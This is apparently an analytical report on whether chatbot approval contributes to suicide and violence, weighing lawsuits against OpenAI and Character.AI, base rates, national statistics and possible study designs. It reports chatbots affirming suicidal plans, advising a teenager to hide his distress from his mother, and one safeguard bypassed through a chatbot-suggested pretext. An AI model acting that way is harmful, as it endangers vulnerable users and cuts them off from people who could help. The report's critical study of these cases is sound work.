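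The strongest candidates are the Soelberg and Miami cases, because the plaintiffs say the chatbot helped create the beliefs that led to the danger. If a man attacks only because he believes in a conspiracy, and believes in it only because of a chatbot, he would not have acted without the chatbot. Each step needs its own evidence. For Soelberg, that would include the complete logs and a medical history from before he used ChatGPT. The Miami suit depends on similar evidence, and the man in that case did not carry out the attack.

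A threat assessor told Mother Jones that individual cases do not prove that chatbots alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives. Approval could still lead someone who was already close to acting to carry out an attack. A list of cases cannot show whether approval raises the number of attacks, because investigators may never hear of people whom a chatbot talked out of one, and some attackers would have used chatbots even if approval had no effect.

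The strongest evidence from a single case would be that a person hesitated, received approval and then went ahead, as Conrad Roy did after Michelle Carter told him to resume his suicide attempt. The closest example in these records is from 22 December, when Chail asked the chatbot whether he could act early. It reassured him, and he booked his train to Windsor the same day. But he had already recorded a video announcing the assassination on 21 December, so the reply is more likely to have affected his timing than his decision.

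## What do the records show in cases of suicide and self-harm?

Families who have lost someone to suicide can often open the person's phone and read the conversations, so these deaths tend to leave a fuller public record than attacks do. Most of that record still comes from lawyers, who choose what to quote. The questions used for the cases of violence apply here too. Many people who are thinking about suicide are torn and tell the chatbot what is holding them back, so the record may also show whether the chatbot supported those reasons or argued against them.

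Help is available to anyone having such thoughts. People in the United States and Canada can call or text 988, and people elsewhere can contact a local crisis line or emergency services.

### The Belgian man and Sewell Setzer

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. He was already deeply anxious about climate change when he started. According to his widow, he asked whether Eliza would save the planet if he died, and it did not try to dissuade him. Eliza also reportedly asked why he had not acted sooner, which is closer to a dare than to permission. His widow believes he would still be alive without the chatbot. She had read the conversations, but only extracts became public, and no lawsuit appears to have followed that would have tested her account.

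Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after about ten months on Character.AI, where he had become attached to a chatbot playing a television character. Its replies about suicide were inconsistent. In one conversation, it told him not to talk like that and said it would not let him hurt himself. In another, according to his mother's lawsuit, he expressed doubts about his plan and it replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. Just before his death, he asked about coming home to the character, and it urged him to. Neither mentioned suicide in that exchange, so the words alone do not show approval, but he may have read them as approval.

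Sewell had other difficulties. A therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder some months earlier, and his parents had recently taken his phone away. His mother, Megan Garcia, says his decline began after he started using the app, but it is unclear whether his suicidal thoughts also began after that.

Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represent Garcia, reports that the judge kept Google and the founders in the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the character had contributed to Sewell's death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, as they did with the Texas families, although Tech Justice Law still listed the case as active in February. If the settlement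 is final, no court will rule in this case on whether the character contributed to his death.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes his conversations at length. The table gives the exchanges most relevant to permission.

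| Date | What Adam wrote | How ChatGPT replied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | When he was anxious, he found it calming that suicide was possible | Many anxious people found such thoughts a comfort |
| 10 March 2025 | Fear of the afterlife and a little hope were holding him back | The part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to" |
| 27 March | He had had a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health | It was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this for now |
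| 27 March, minutes later | He wanted to leave a sign of his plan so that someone would stop him | It asked him not to |
| 10 April | He did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong | He did not owe them his survival, and it could help him write to them |

The reply of 10 March, as the family's lawyers quote it, supported Adam's restraint, although they present the exchange as encouragement. The reply of 10 April is much closer to permission. It dismissed a reason for living that Adam had given ChatGPT the previous autumn, when he said he lived mainly for his family.

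ChatGPT also told Adam many times to get help. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI counted more than 100 times when ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or people he trusted. A *Washington Post* analysis found 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. The two counts probably differ because they measure different things. Adam's father saw helpline messages "again and again" in the conversations, according to a *New York Times* article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, so both sides agree that ChatGPT often gave them.

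According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. This is weak evidence of encouragement, because chatbots usually write more than their users and the count presumably includes messages about suicide helplines. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam detailed practical information, which is more serious but concerns practical help rather than approval.

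Adam's suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT. The day before he died, he told it that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. He had lived with those thoughts for around five years, but the complaint describes four attempts in the three weeks before his death. Something may have changed in those weeks, and ChatGPT's replies are one possible cause among several. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o cannot have caused those replies, because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died.

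### The suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Their petition summarises the claims and appears with a judge's order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

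| Person | Age | Harm alleged | Claim of unlawfully aiding or encouraging suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death | Yes, and of manslaughter |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death | Yes |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Death | Yes |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death | Yes |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | No |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | No |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions | No |

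The petition is a poor guide to what happened in each case. It attributes every death, including Adam's, to "AI-related delusional disorder" combined with suicidal thoughts, but the conversations quoted in Adam's complaint show no sign of delusions. The last column does not show whether the families have evidence of practical help or of encouragement, because the law on aiding or encouraging suicide covers both.

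Shamblin's case is the clearest published example of chatbot approval. His parents say that on his last night ChatGPT affirmed his decision to end his life for hours, told him it was not there to stop him, and gave him a crisis number only after more than four hours. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that his parents blame GPT-4o for his mental illness as well as his death. If they are right about the illness, the approval that night was only the end of a longer process. The approval may have mattered more if he was already ill, because he would have been less able to restrain himself.

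All seven suits and the Raine case are now part of a single proceeding. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 suits and paused them until another judge could take over. OpenAI supported the move, while Adam's parents and the bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, Soelberg's mother, opposed it. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, with Judge Ethan Schulman presiding, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagreed over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and no reported ruling has decided whether it caused any of the deaths.

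### Cases from 2026

The Lebanese family in that headline lost their son Mathias Habib, 15, in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed their suit, one of the 33, in October. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first mostly for schoolwork. The suit says ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and brought up dark ideas unprompted. In late March he told it he was having suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should kill himself.

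This is as direct a request for permission as any in these records, but the published account does not include ChatGPT's answer. According to the account, ChatGPT described the deaths of ancient philosophers admiringly, did not end the conversation or alert anyone, and later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. His father also points out that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Both are ordinary terms in a discussion of Stoicism, so the count is weak evidence, far weaker than ChatGPT's direct answer to his question would be.

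Even less is public about three other suits:

- In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in the United States. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that she also accuses the company of failing to deal with dangerous conversations.
- In July, a Californian with bipolar disorder sued in San Francisco. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports his claim that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness is an obvious alternative explanation, though he can testify about how the replies affected him, which most of the people in these cases cannot.
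- In November, a North Carolina couple's suit against Google moved to a federal court in California. They say that Gemini, on a laptop issued by a school, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

Sophie Rottenberg's death, which is not the subject of any of these suits, shows how a chatbot could matter without approving of anything. She died in February 2025 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know how bad things were. Her mother, Laura Reiley, has not said that Harry told Sophie to die, but is concerned that Sophie could share her distress where nobody could act on it.

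### Why advice to keep quiet may matter more than a yes

In Adam's record, ChatGPT frequently advises him to seek help, but on 27 March it advises him not to confide in his mother. One reason for the mixed advice is how OpenAI had trained the model. A member of its safety team told the *New York Times* that ChatGPT was meant to keep talking about suicide while directing people to helplines, because users found it jarring when it cut them off, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI has also acknowledged that some safeguards may fail in longer conversations, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reports. ChatGPT can therefore refer a user to help correctly and undermine that referral later in the same conversation.

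People may take a personal reply more seriously than a helpline message, which is much the same for everyone. ChatGPT's reply about Adam's mother drew on what he had just said about her, so he could easily have taken it as advice and the helpline messages as a formality. No experiment has tested this on people in crisis, but it would explain how someone could receive 100 referrals without using them.

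Advice to keep quiet also lasts longer than a single approval. An explicit yes lowers restraint when the person reads it. Secrecy removes the people who might object later, notice a change or simply come into the room. Suppose that each week there is a 10% chance that someone finds out and steps in. Over eight weeks, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

If the chatbot's advice halves the weekly chance to 5%, the figure falls to 34%. The advice can have this effect even if the chatbot never approves of suicide, in which case a search of the conversation for approval would find none.

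Chatbots in the Stanford logs discouraged suicide far more often than they encouraged it, so outright approval seems to be the less common failure. Replies like "It's wise not to tell her yet" are also harder to catch, because they sound considerate and might even be good advice about an abusive parent.

Two reservations apply. Adam was already hiding his attempts. On 22 March he told ChatGPT that nobody else knew of them, and five days later it advised him not to confide in his mother. To that extent, the advice gave permission for secrecy he had already chosen. But he then wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, and ChatGPT argued against that wish. This is the clearest instance in his record of ChatGPT opposing something that might have protected him. The second reservation is that an explicit yes could be decisive for someone who has paused at the last moment, as Michelle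 Carter's instruction to Conrad Roy seems to have been.

Sophie's case shows how hard it is to measure the effect of secrecy. Without ChatGPT, she might have told her therapist or nobody. Reiley told WKBW that the family cannot know whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person without it.

### Claims that arrive together

Complaints tend to combine several accusations. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists endorsing suicidal thoughts, giving information about self-harm and reinforcing delusions among the allegations in the coordinated suits. Lawyers have good reason to plead them together, since they need to win on only one. To learn whether approval contributed to a death, we have to separate its effect from those of the other alleged conduct.

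| Claim | Example from the Raine complaint | It made a difference only if |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | ChatGPT told Adam he did not owe his parents his survival | Concern for them had been restraining him |
| Isolation | It advised him not to confide in his mother | He would otherwise have told someone who could help |
| Emotional dependence | By March he was using it for nearly four hours a day, and had called it his "primary lifeline" | It replaced people, sleep or treatment that would have protected him |
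| Failure to intervene | OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, but nobody raised an alarm | An alarm would have reached someone in time |

A user can come to depend on a chatbot that never gives permission to act, as may have happened with Sophie, but dependence can also make permission more powerful. According to the complaint, Adam once said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, and ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, whereas it had seen everything. That reply does not approve of suicide, but it presents ChatGPT as closer to Adam than his brother was.

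Mehrotra, a professor at Brown University's school of public health, told Fortune (2025) that as a doctor he has a duty to act when he thinks a patient is at high risk of suicide, if necessary by restricting the patient's liberty. Chatbots have no such duty. A family could win a claim of failure to intervene even if every reply had been neutral. The numbers in the complaint are weaker evidence than they look, because only 23 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 90% confidence. But Adam had stated his intentions plainly in several messages, so a person reading them would have understood his intentions without a score.

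### The arguments about causation

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, predicts that causation will be the deciding issue in the negligence and wrongful-death claims in such suits. In California, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, though it need not have been the only or main cause.

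In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI argued that a full reading of Adam's conversations shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts going back several years. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family's original complaint quoted selectively. Any complaint can do that, and checking requires the full transcripts. OpenAI filed them under seal, but reported in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them private.

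Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that he would have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. On the threshold account, it also makes him someone whom approval could affect, which weakens the argument from prior risk. The main question is whether ChatGPT's replies raised his risk.

His parents' lawyers say ChatGPT made him worse. Flagged messages increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. That could be because ChatGPT was making him worse, or because he was getting worse for other reasons and writing to it more.

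OpenAI also blames what Adam and others did. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the company cited misuse of ChatGPT as a possible cause and doubted whether anyone could assign a cause. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that, according to the filing, Adam failed to heed warnings and tried to get around safeguards, and other people failed to respond to his obvious distress. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

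The complaint partly supports Edelson on the safeguards. ChatGPT at first refused to answer one of Adam's questions, and he got round the refusal by giving an innocent reason for asking. But ChatGPT had itself suggested a reason of that kind earlier.

The claim about other people is harder to judge. OpenAI says that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly asked people for help and they had ignored him. His father told the US Senate that the family had no idea he was suicidal, and described them searching his phone for evidence of bullying (Raine, 2025). Both accounts could be true, because a hint that seems obvious to the person giving it can be easy for others to miss. In one such case described in the complaint, Adam tried to get his mother to notice an injury, and she did not remark on it. ChatGPT told him that this felt like confirmation of his worst fears, and that he was not invisible to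 it. If people had already failed to respond, ChatGPT's later advice to keep quiet may have done him less harm. But it had also encouraged him to see his mother's silence as proof that she did not notice his pain, although neither he nor ChatGPT knew her side of the story.

Edelson says OpenAI has no explanation for Adam's last hours, and the complaint raises the question of why he died when he did. In the final conversation, ChatGPT noted that he had chosen a date in August, but he died that same morning in April. Several things could have brought the date forward, including alcohol, exhaustion, practical help and what ChatGPT wrote about his reasons for wanting to die. The full transcript may show whether he was still speaking of August when he read that last reply.

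## How many such cases would there be if chatbots had no effect?

ChatGPT has so many users that tens of thousands of them would die by suicide each year even if it influenced nobody. Some of these users would have talked to it about suicide beforehand, and some of their families would find the conversations. To judge how strong the reported cases are as evidence, we need to know roughly how many would occur by coincidence.

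### Expected deaths

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of users by the suicide rate. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the World Health Organization's figures for 2021, which are 727,000 suicides worldwide and an age-standardised rate of 8.9 per 100,000 people. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so the expected number of suicides among them is

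900,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 ≈ 80,000 a year

By December, weekly users had passed 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. That raises the estimate to about 107,000 a year, or 290 a day.

These figures assume that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the world's average rate, but rates differ between countries. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) gives 4.0 per 100,000 for the Eastern Mediterranean and 10.1 for both Europe and Southeast Asia. In the United States the rate was 13.7 in 2024, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*. The marketing site Airefs estimates that 18% of ChatGPT's visitors are in the United States and 10.4% are in India. These estimates are rough because they come from a panel that tracks web traffic, but the Indian share is close to the 12.5%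 implied by TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*, which reports that OpenAI's chief executive gave a figure of 100 million weekly users in India when ChatGPT had about 800 million in total.

Including young children lowers the world's average suicide rate, because they rarely die by suicide, but few of them have a ChatGPT account. If a quarter of the world's people are too young to use ChatGPT and almost none of them die by suicide, the rate among everyone else is about 11.9.

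| Assumptions | Expected suicides a year |
|---|---|
| 900 million users, world rate | 80,000 |
| 1.2 billion users, world rate | 107,000 |
| 1.2 billion users, with the US rate for Americans and the Southeast Asian rate for Indians | 119,000 |
| 1.2 billion users, world rate without young children | 142,000 |

Airefs also reports that 53% of users are between 18 and 34. Their age does not lower the estimate much, at least for Americans. *US suicide rate declines 2%*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, gives a rate of 15.2 for people aged 15 to 34, slightly above the national average.

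The people who use chatbots most may already be at higher risk. In the survey *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, greater AI use was associated with 29% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. If depressed people turn to chatbots more often, suicide will be more common among users even if chatbots cause none of the deaths.

The same calculation works for homicide. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the world's homicide rate in 2021 at about 5.8 victims per 100,000 people. If 1.2 billion ChatGPT users killed at that rate, they would commit about 70,000 killings a year. This estimate is cruder than the one for suicide, because some killers have several victims and homicide rates vary even more between countries.

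For mass attacks, it is easier to start with the number of attackers. Suppose a country has 30 such attacks a year and half the people of the attackers' age use a chatbot every week. About 15 of the attackers would be users even if chatbots had no effect. People ask chatbots about whatever is on their minds, so several of the 15 would probably have asked about weapons or earlier attacks.

### How many users are at risk?

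In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. With 1.2 billion, the same shares would be 1.8 million and 840,000.

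OpenAI does not seem to have updated the shares. In May, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported better results in internal tests but gave no new estimate of how many users are at risk. Four months later, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the 2025 figures.

The estimates are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose only 0.05% of users are really planning suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag 0.145% of all users, almost the published figure, and more than two-thirds of those flags would be false alarms.

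A million people a week is not surprising for a service of this size. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* (Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues) cites a survey estimate that 2.9 million Americans aged 12 or over attempted suicide in 2024, which is about one in 100 people of that age and about 60 people for every suicide death. OpenAI's percentages therefore show how many vulnerable people ChatGPT reaches, but not whether it makes them more or less likely to act.

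They also show how rarely a death follows. An estimated 107,000 deaths a year is about 2,050 a week. Even if all of those people had told ChatGPT about their plans in their last week, they would be only one in 880 of the 1.8 million. So nearly everyone who gets a dangerous reply will survive the week, however harmful such replies are.

### What the number of reported cases can show

Nobody knows how many of the users who die by suicide had discussed it with ChatGPT. If 1% had, there would be about 1,070 such deaths a year by coincidence. The coordinated proceeding in California contains 33 suits, not all of which concern a death, so the reported cases are far fewer than could occur by coincidence alone.

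That doesn't mean that chatbots have no effect, because most cases never become public. Someone has to unlock the phone, find the conversation and decide to tell a lawyer or a journalist. If C is the number of coincidental deaths, E the number that chatbots cause and q the share that become public, then

public cases = q × (C + E)

Suppose there are 40 public cases and 1,000 coincidental deaths. If 4% of deaths become public cases, there were 1,000 deaths in all, and chatbots caused none of them. If 2% do, there were 2,000 deaths, and chatbots caused half of them. We can't tell which is true without an estimate of q, the share of deaths that become public cases.

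Families usually say that the chatbot approved of the death, not only that their relative used one. Some deaths would also follow approval by coincidence. If chatbots approve in 1% of conversations about suicide, and approval has no effect, about 11 of the 1,070 deaths would still come after an approving reply. If they approve in 10% of such conversations, about 107 would. An approving reply in one person's log is therefore weak evidence of an effect until we know how often similar people received one and survived. The person's messages just before and after the reply can still be informative, as in the cases already described.

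### What national figures can and cannot rule out

If chatbots had greatly increased the number of suicides, the increase should appear in national statistics, but it does not, at least in the United States. The country had 49,476 suicides in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 49,316 in 2023. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives 48,824 for 2024 and a provisional 48,789 for 2025. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) found that the rate had not changed significantly since 2018.

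If weekly users accounted for half of American suicides and using a chatbot raised a person's risk by 20%, there would be about 10% more suicides, or nearly 4,900 extra deaths a year. An increase that large is hard to reconcile with the figures unless something else reduced suicides by a similar amount.

The 988 crisis line may have slightly reduced suicides in the United States, where it was introduced in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports that suicides among young adults fell after the launch, most of all in the states where use of the line grew most. If 988 prevented some suicides in the same years that chatbots caused others, the national total would show only the net effect.

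A small effect would not be visible in suicide totals, even without a rival influence. A 1% rise in American suicides would be about 490 deaths a year. The total fell by 492 between 2023 and 2024, and nobody can say exactly why. If suicides occur independently, chance alone would typically move the total by about 310 in either direction from one year to the next, so a rise of 490 would not stand out reliably. Worldwide, a 1% rise among ChatGPT's users would mean about 1,070 extra deaths a year, which is many times the number of reported cases but only 0.15% of all suicides.

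Figures for particular ages are no clearer. Singichetti and colleagues counted visits to American emergency departments for suspected suicide attempts. Among adolescents, these fell from 99.6 per 10,000 visits in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose to 78.9 in 2025. Most of the recent rise of nearly 8% came from a 5% fall in adolescents' visits for any reason. The number of suspected attempts rose by only about 2%, so the higher rate is weak evidence that chatbots had an effect.

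The largest increase since 2021 was among people aged 55 to 64, from 8.3 to 9.6 per 10,000 visits. That age group makes up only about 9% of ChatGPT's users, according to Airefs, and most of the increase had occurred by 2022, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because older people may have had different reasons for attempting suicide.

### Why a small shift can matter for rare acts

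If approval lowers a person's threshold for acting, the effect depends on how rare the act is. Suppose the strength of people's motives follows a normal curve, and approval lowers everyone's threshold by a tenth of a standard deviation.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average motive | People who act, per million | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, lowered to 0.9 | 158,700, rising to 184,100 | 16% |
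| 4.0, lowered to 3.9 | 32, rising to 48 | 52% |

The same shift increases the rare act by a much larger proportion. Far from the average, the curve falls so steeply that people just short of the threshold are numerous relative to those beyond it. For a high threshold t and a small reduction d, the number who act grows by a factor of about e^(td), or roughly 1.5 when t is 4 and d is 0.1. The common act still gains far more people, about 25,000 per million compared with 16 per million for the rare act.

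On the same curve, a yearly suicide rate of 8.9 per 100,000 corresponds to a threshold of about 3.75 standard deviations. Lowering the threshold by 0.0025 standard deviations would raise the number of suicides by 1%. Even with a perfect measure of people's willingness to act, an experiment would need about 2.5 million people in each group to detect this shift reliably. The chatbot experiments described earlier had at most a few thousand participants, so they could miss an effect that would cause hundreds of deaths a year.

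The 52% depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured for motives this extreme. If motives followed an exponential curve with the same spread, lowering the threshold by 0.1 would raise the number of people who act by about 11%, however rare the act was. The calculation also assumes that approval affects everyone equally and leaves their motives unchanged.

Only some people at risk receive approval. If these people would account for a share s of all deaths if approval had no effect, and approval raises their risk by a proportion r, total deaths rise by s × r. For example, if they would account for one in 50 deaths and approval raises their risk by half, the total rises by 1%. A rise too small to see in national figures could therefore mean a serious danger to the people who receive approving replies.

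### A comparison with celebrity suicides

Researchers have estimated the effect of another influence on suicide, news that a celebrity has died by suicide. In a 2020 review in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined 14 studies and found that suicides rose by 13% after such reports, usually measured over about four weeks. Where reports described the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Reports about suicide in general were not clearly associated with the number of deaths.

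One of the largest known increases followed the death of the actor Robin Williams in August 2014. David Fink and colleagues estimated that the United States had 1,841 more suicides than expected over the next five months, a rise of about 10%.

These effects are visible because millions of people hear the news within hours. At present rates, about 3,740 Americans die by suicide in any four weeks. A 13% rise adds nearly 490 deaths, about eight times the variation expected by chance. The same 490 deaths spread over a year would be the 1% rise that nobody could detect. Conversations with chatbots are spread out in this way, because users start them privately and at different times.

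The media studies make an effect from chatbots more plausible, since they suggest that words alone can change how many people die. But they are a poor guide to the size of that effect. An approving reply gives users an opinion about their own plans, rather than an example to follow as a celebrity's death does. News reports also reach many people who were not looking for them, whereas a user who asks a chatbot whether to die is already at risk.

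### Harm that chatbots prevent

In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published the best-known evidence that chatbots prevent deaths, a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. People who disliked the app had probably stopped using it before the survey, and nobody can check what the thirty students would have done without it. The lawsuits have much the same weakness, since they also rely on a belief about what would have happened without the chatbot.

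Other findings fit the idea that chatbots prevent some harm. Even in the Stanford logs, which came from users who reported harm, chatbots discouraged suicide more often than not. The moderating effect that Conlon and Schwardmann found in everyday choices was larger among people who used AI at least weekly, though someone in a crisis might respond differently.

Chatbots could also save lives by referring people to a crisis line. The medical news site AJMC (2026) notes earlier evidence that people who contact such lines often have fewer suicidal thoughts immediately afterwards. But a referral helps only if the user acts on it, and Adam Raine apparently did not.

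Researchers know little about chatbot use by people with suicidal thoughts, delusions or mania, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots in distress. Its survey covers what led them to a chatbot, how the exchange went and how they responded afterwards. The answers could show how often people believe a chatbot helped or harmed them, but the survey cannot include anyone who died.

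### Evidence from health records

Doctors' notes are a less selective source than lawsuits because they include patients who never blamed a chatbot. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental-health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for mentions of AI between December 2022 and April 2026, and read the notes of patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

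They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently made psychosis worse, or 0.013% of the total. The chatbot seemed to have amplified symptoms the patient already had in 18 of these cases, and to have set off symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three. This suggests that chatbots more often add to an illness than create one, but the raters saw only the clinicians' notes, not the conversations.

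The 28 are probably an undercount, because clinicians do not always ask about chatbots or record the answer. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania measures something different, although Bergson and colleagues think their figure agrees with it. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients over more than three years whose symptoms a chatbot had apparently made worse.

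Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of a group of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes. People in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. But clinicians may also look harder for a trigger in a first episode, and so ask about chatbots more often.

Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024. Factors other than the model could help explain this timing. More than half of the study period fell after the release, ChatGPT's audience was growing quickly, and doctors were learning from news coverage to look for such cases. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation. Their study also did not examine whether any of the patients later harmed themselves or anyone else.

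### Studies that could find an effect

To find an effect, researchers need people who were equally likely to act but received different replies. Several designs could come close.

| Design | Comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Matched logs | How often chatbots approved in the last weeks of users who died, and in the same number of weeks for survivors who had voiced similar plans | People closer to acting may draw more approval from a chatbot |
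| Random release | Deaths among users who get a safer model early, and among those who get it later | Someone must link accounts to death records |
| Regional trends | Changes in deaths where chatbot use grew quickly, and where it grew slowly | Places differ in other ways |
| Outages | Deaths or crisis calls while a chatbot is unavailable, and at the same hours in other weeks | Outages are short, so few deaths occur during them |

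Suppose researchers obtained complete logs for 500 users who had died and 500 matched survivors, and found that chatbots had given approval to 50 of those who died and 25 of the survivors. The odds of having received approval would be about twice as high among those who died. The researchers could then compare people who had written almost the same things before the chatbot replied, to see whether severity explained the difference. This is the most direct test of approval's effect, and it needs far fewer people than the other tests.

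Comparing regions would have the same problem as the study of 988. According to AJMC, states where people used the line more may also have introduced other mental-health programmes, and their suicide rates were already following different trends. Places where chatbot use grew fastest may likewise be richer, younger or more urban.

Changes to a model give researchers precise dates, but a brief change may cause too few extra deaths to detect. OpenAI began to withdraw one GPT-4o update after three days. If ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and the update raised each user's risk of suicide by 10% for four days, it would have caused about 50 extra deaths, among roughly 8,000 suicides worldwide in those days.

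Random release is the strongest design for finding an overall effect, because chance decides who gets which model. It need not expose anyone to extra danger, since companies often introduce updates gradually anyway. The main obstacle is the number of people it requires. The table shows how many each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in suicides over one year, at the usual standard of statistical significance.

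| Participants | Difference in suicides | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, at the world's suicide rate | 1% | 1.8 billion |
| Ordinary users, at the world's suicide rate | 10% | 19 million |
| Users with a 1% yearly risk of suicide | 10% | 160,000 |

A trial could detect a 10% difference, particularly among users whom OpenAI's systems have already flagged as at risk, but even a trial that included every ChatGPT user could not detect a 1% difference. The trial would measure the combined effect of all the changes in the model's behaviour, including practical help and advice to keep quiet, so researchers would still need the conversation logs to isolate the effect of approval. They would also need strict privacy rules, because OpenAI holds the conversations and public authorities hold the death records.

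## What should a chatbot do when someone is looking for approval?

When the man with the angry message asks whether it's okay to send it, a chatbot can approve, object, stay neutral or refuse to discuss it. If he has asked every night for a month, or has begun to threaten his brother, the chatbot's company can also limit the conversation or alert somebody. Experiments support some changes to individual replies fairly well, but the case for limits and alerts relies more on inference because most of the evidence on long conversations comes from records rather than experiments.

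### Single replies

If an act is likely to hurt someone, the chatbot should say plainly that it is a bad idea. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies for approval, so avoiding the question of right and wrong is not a safe default. Participants were also more likely to apologise or admit fault after a disapproving reply than after an approving one. This is good evidence about everyday quarrels, but it does not show that disapproval would stop an attack or a suicide.

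Some neutral replies address the question rather than avoid it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeing chatbot with one instructed to stay impartial and present several perspectives. Two of its studies added a third chatbot that questioned users' views. A similar comparison could show whether people take a balanced reply as permission to act, as they seem to do with a non-committal one.

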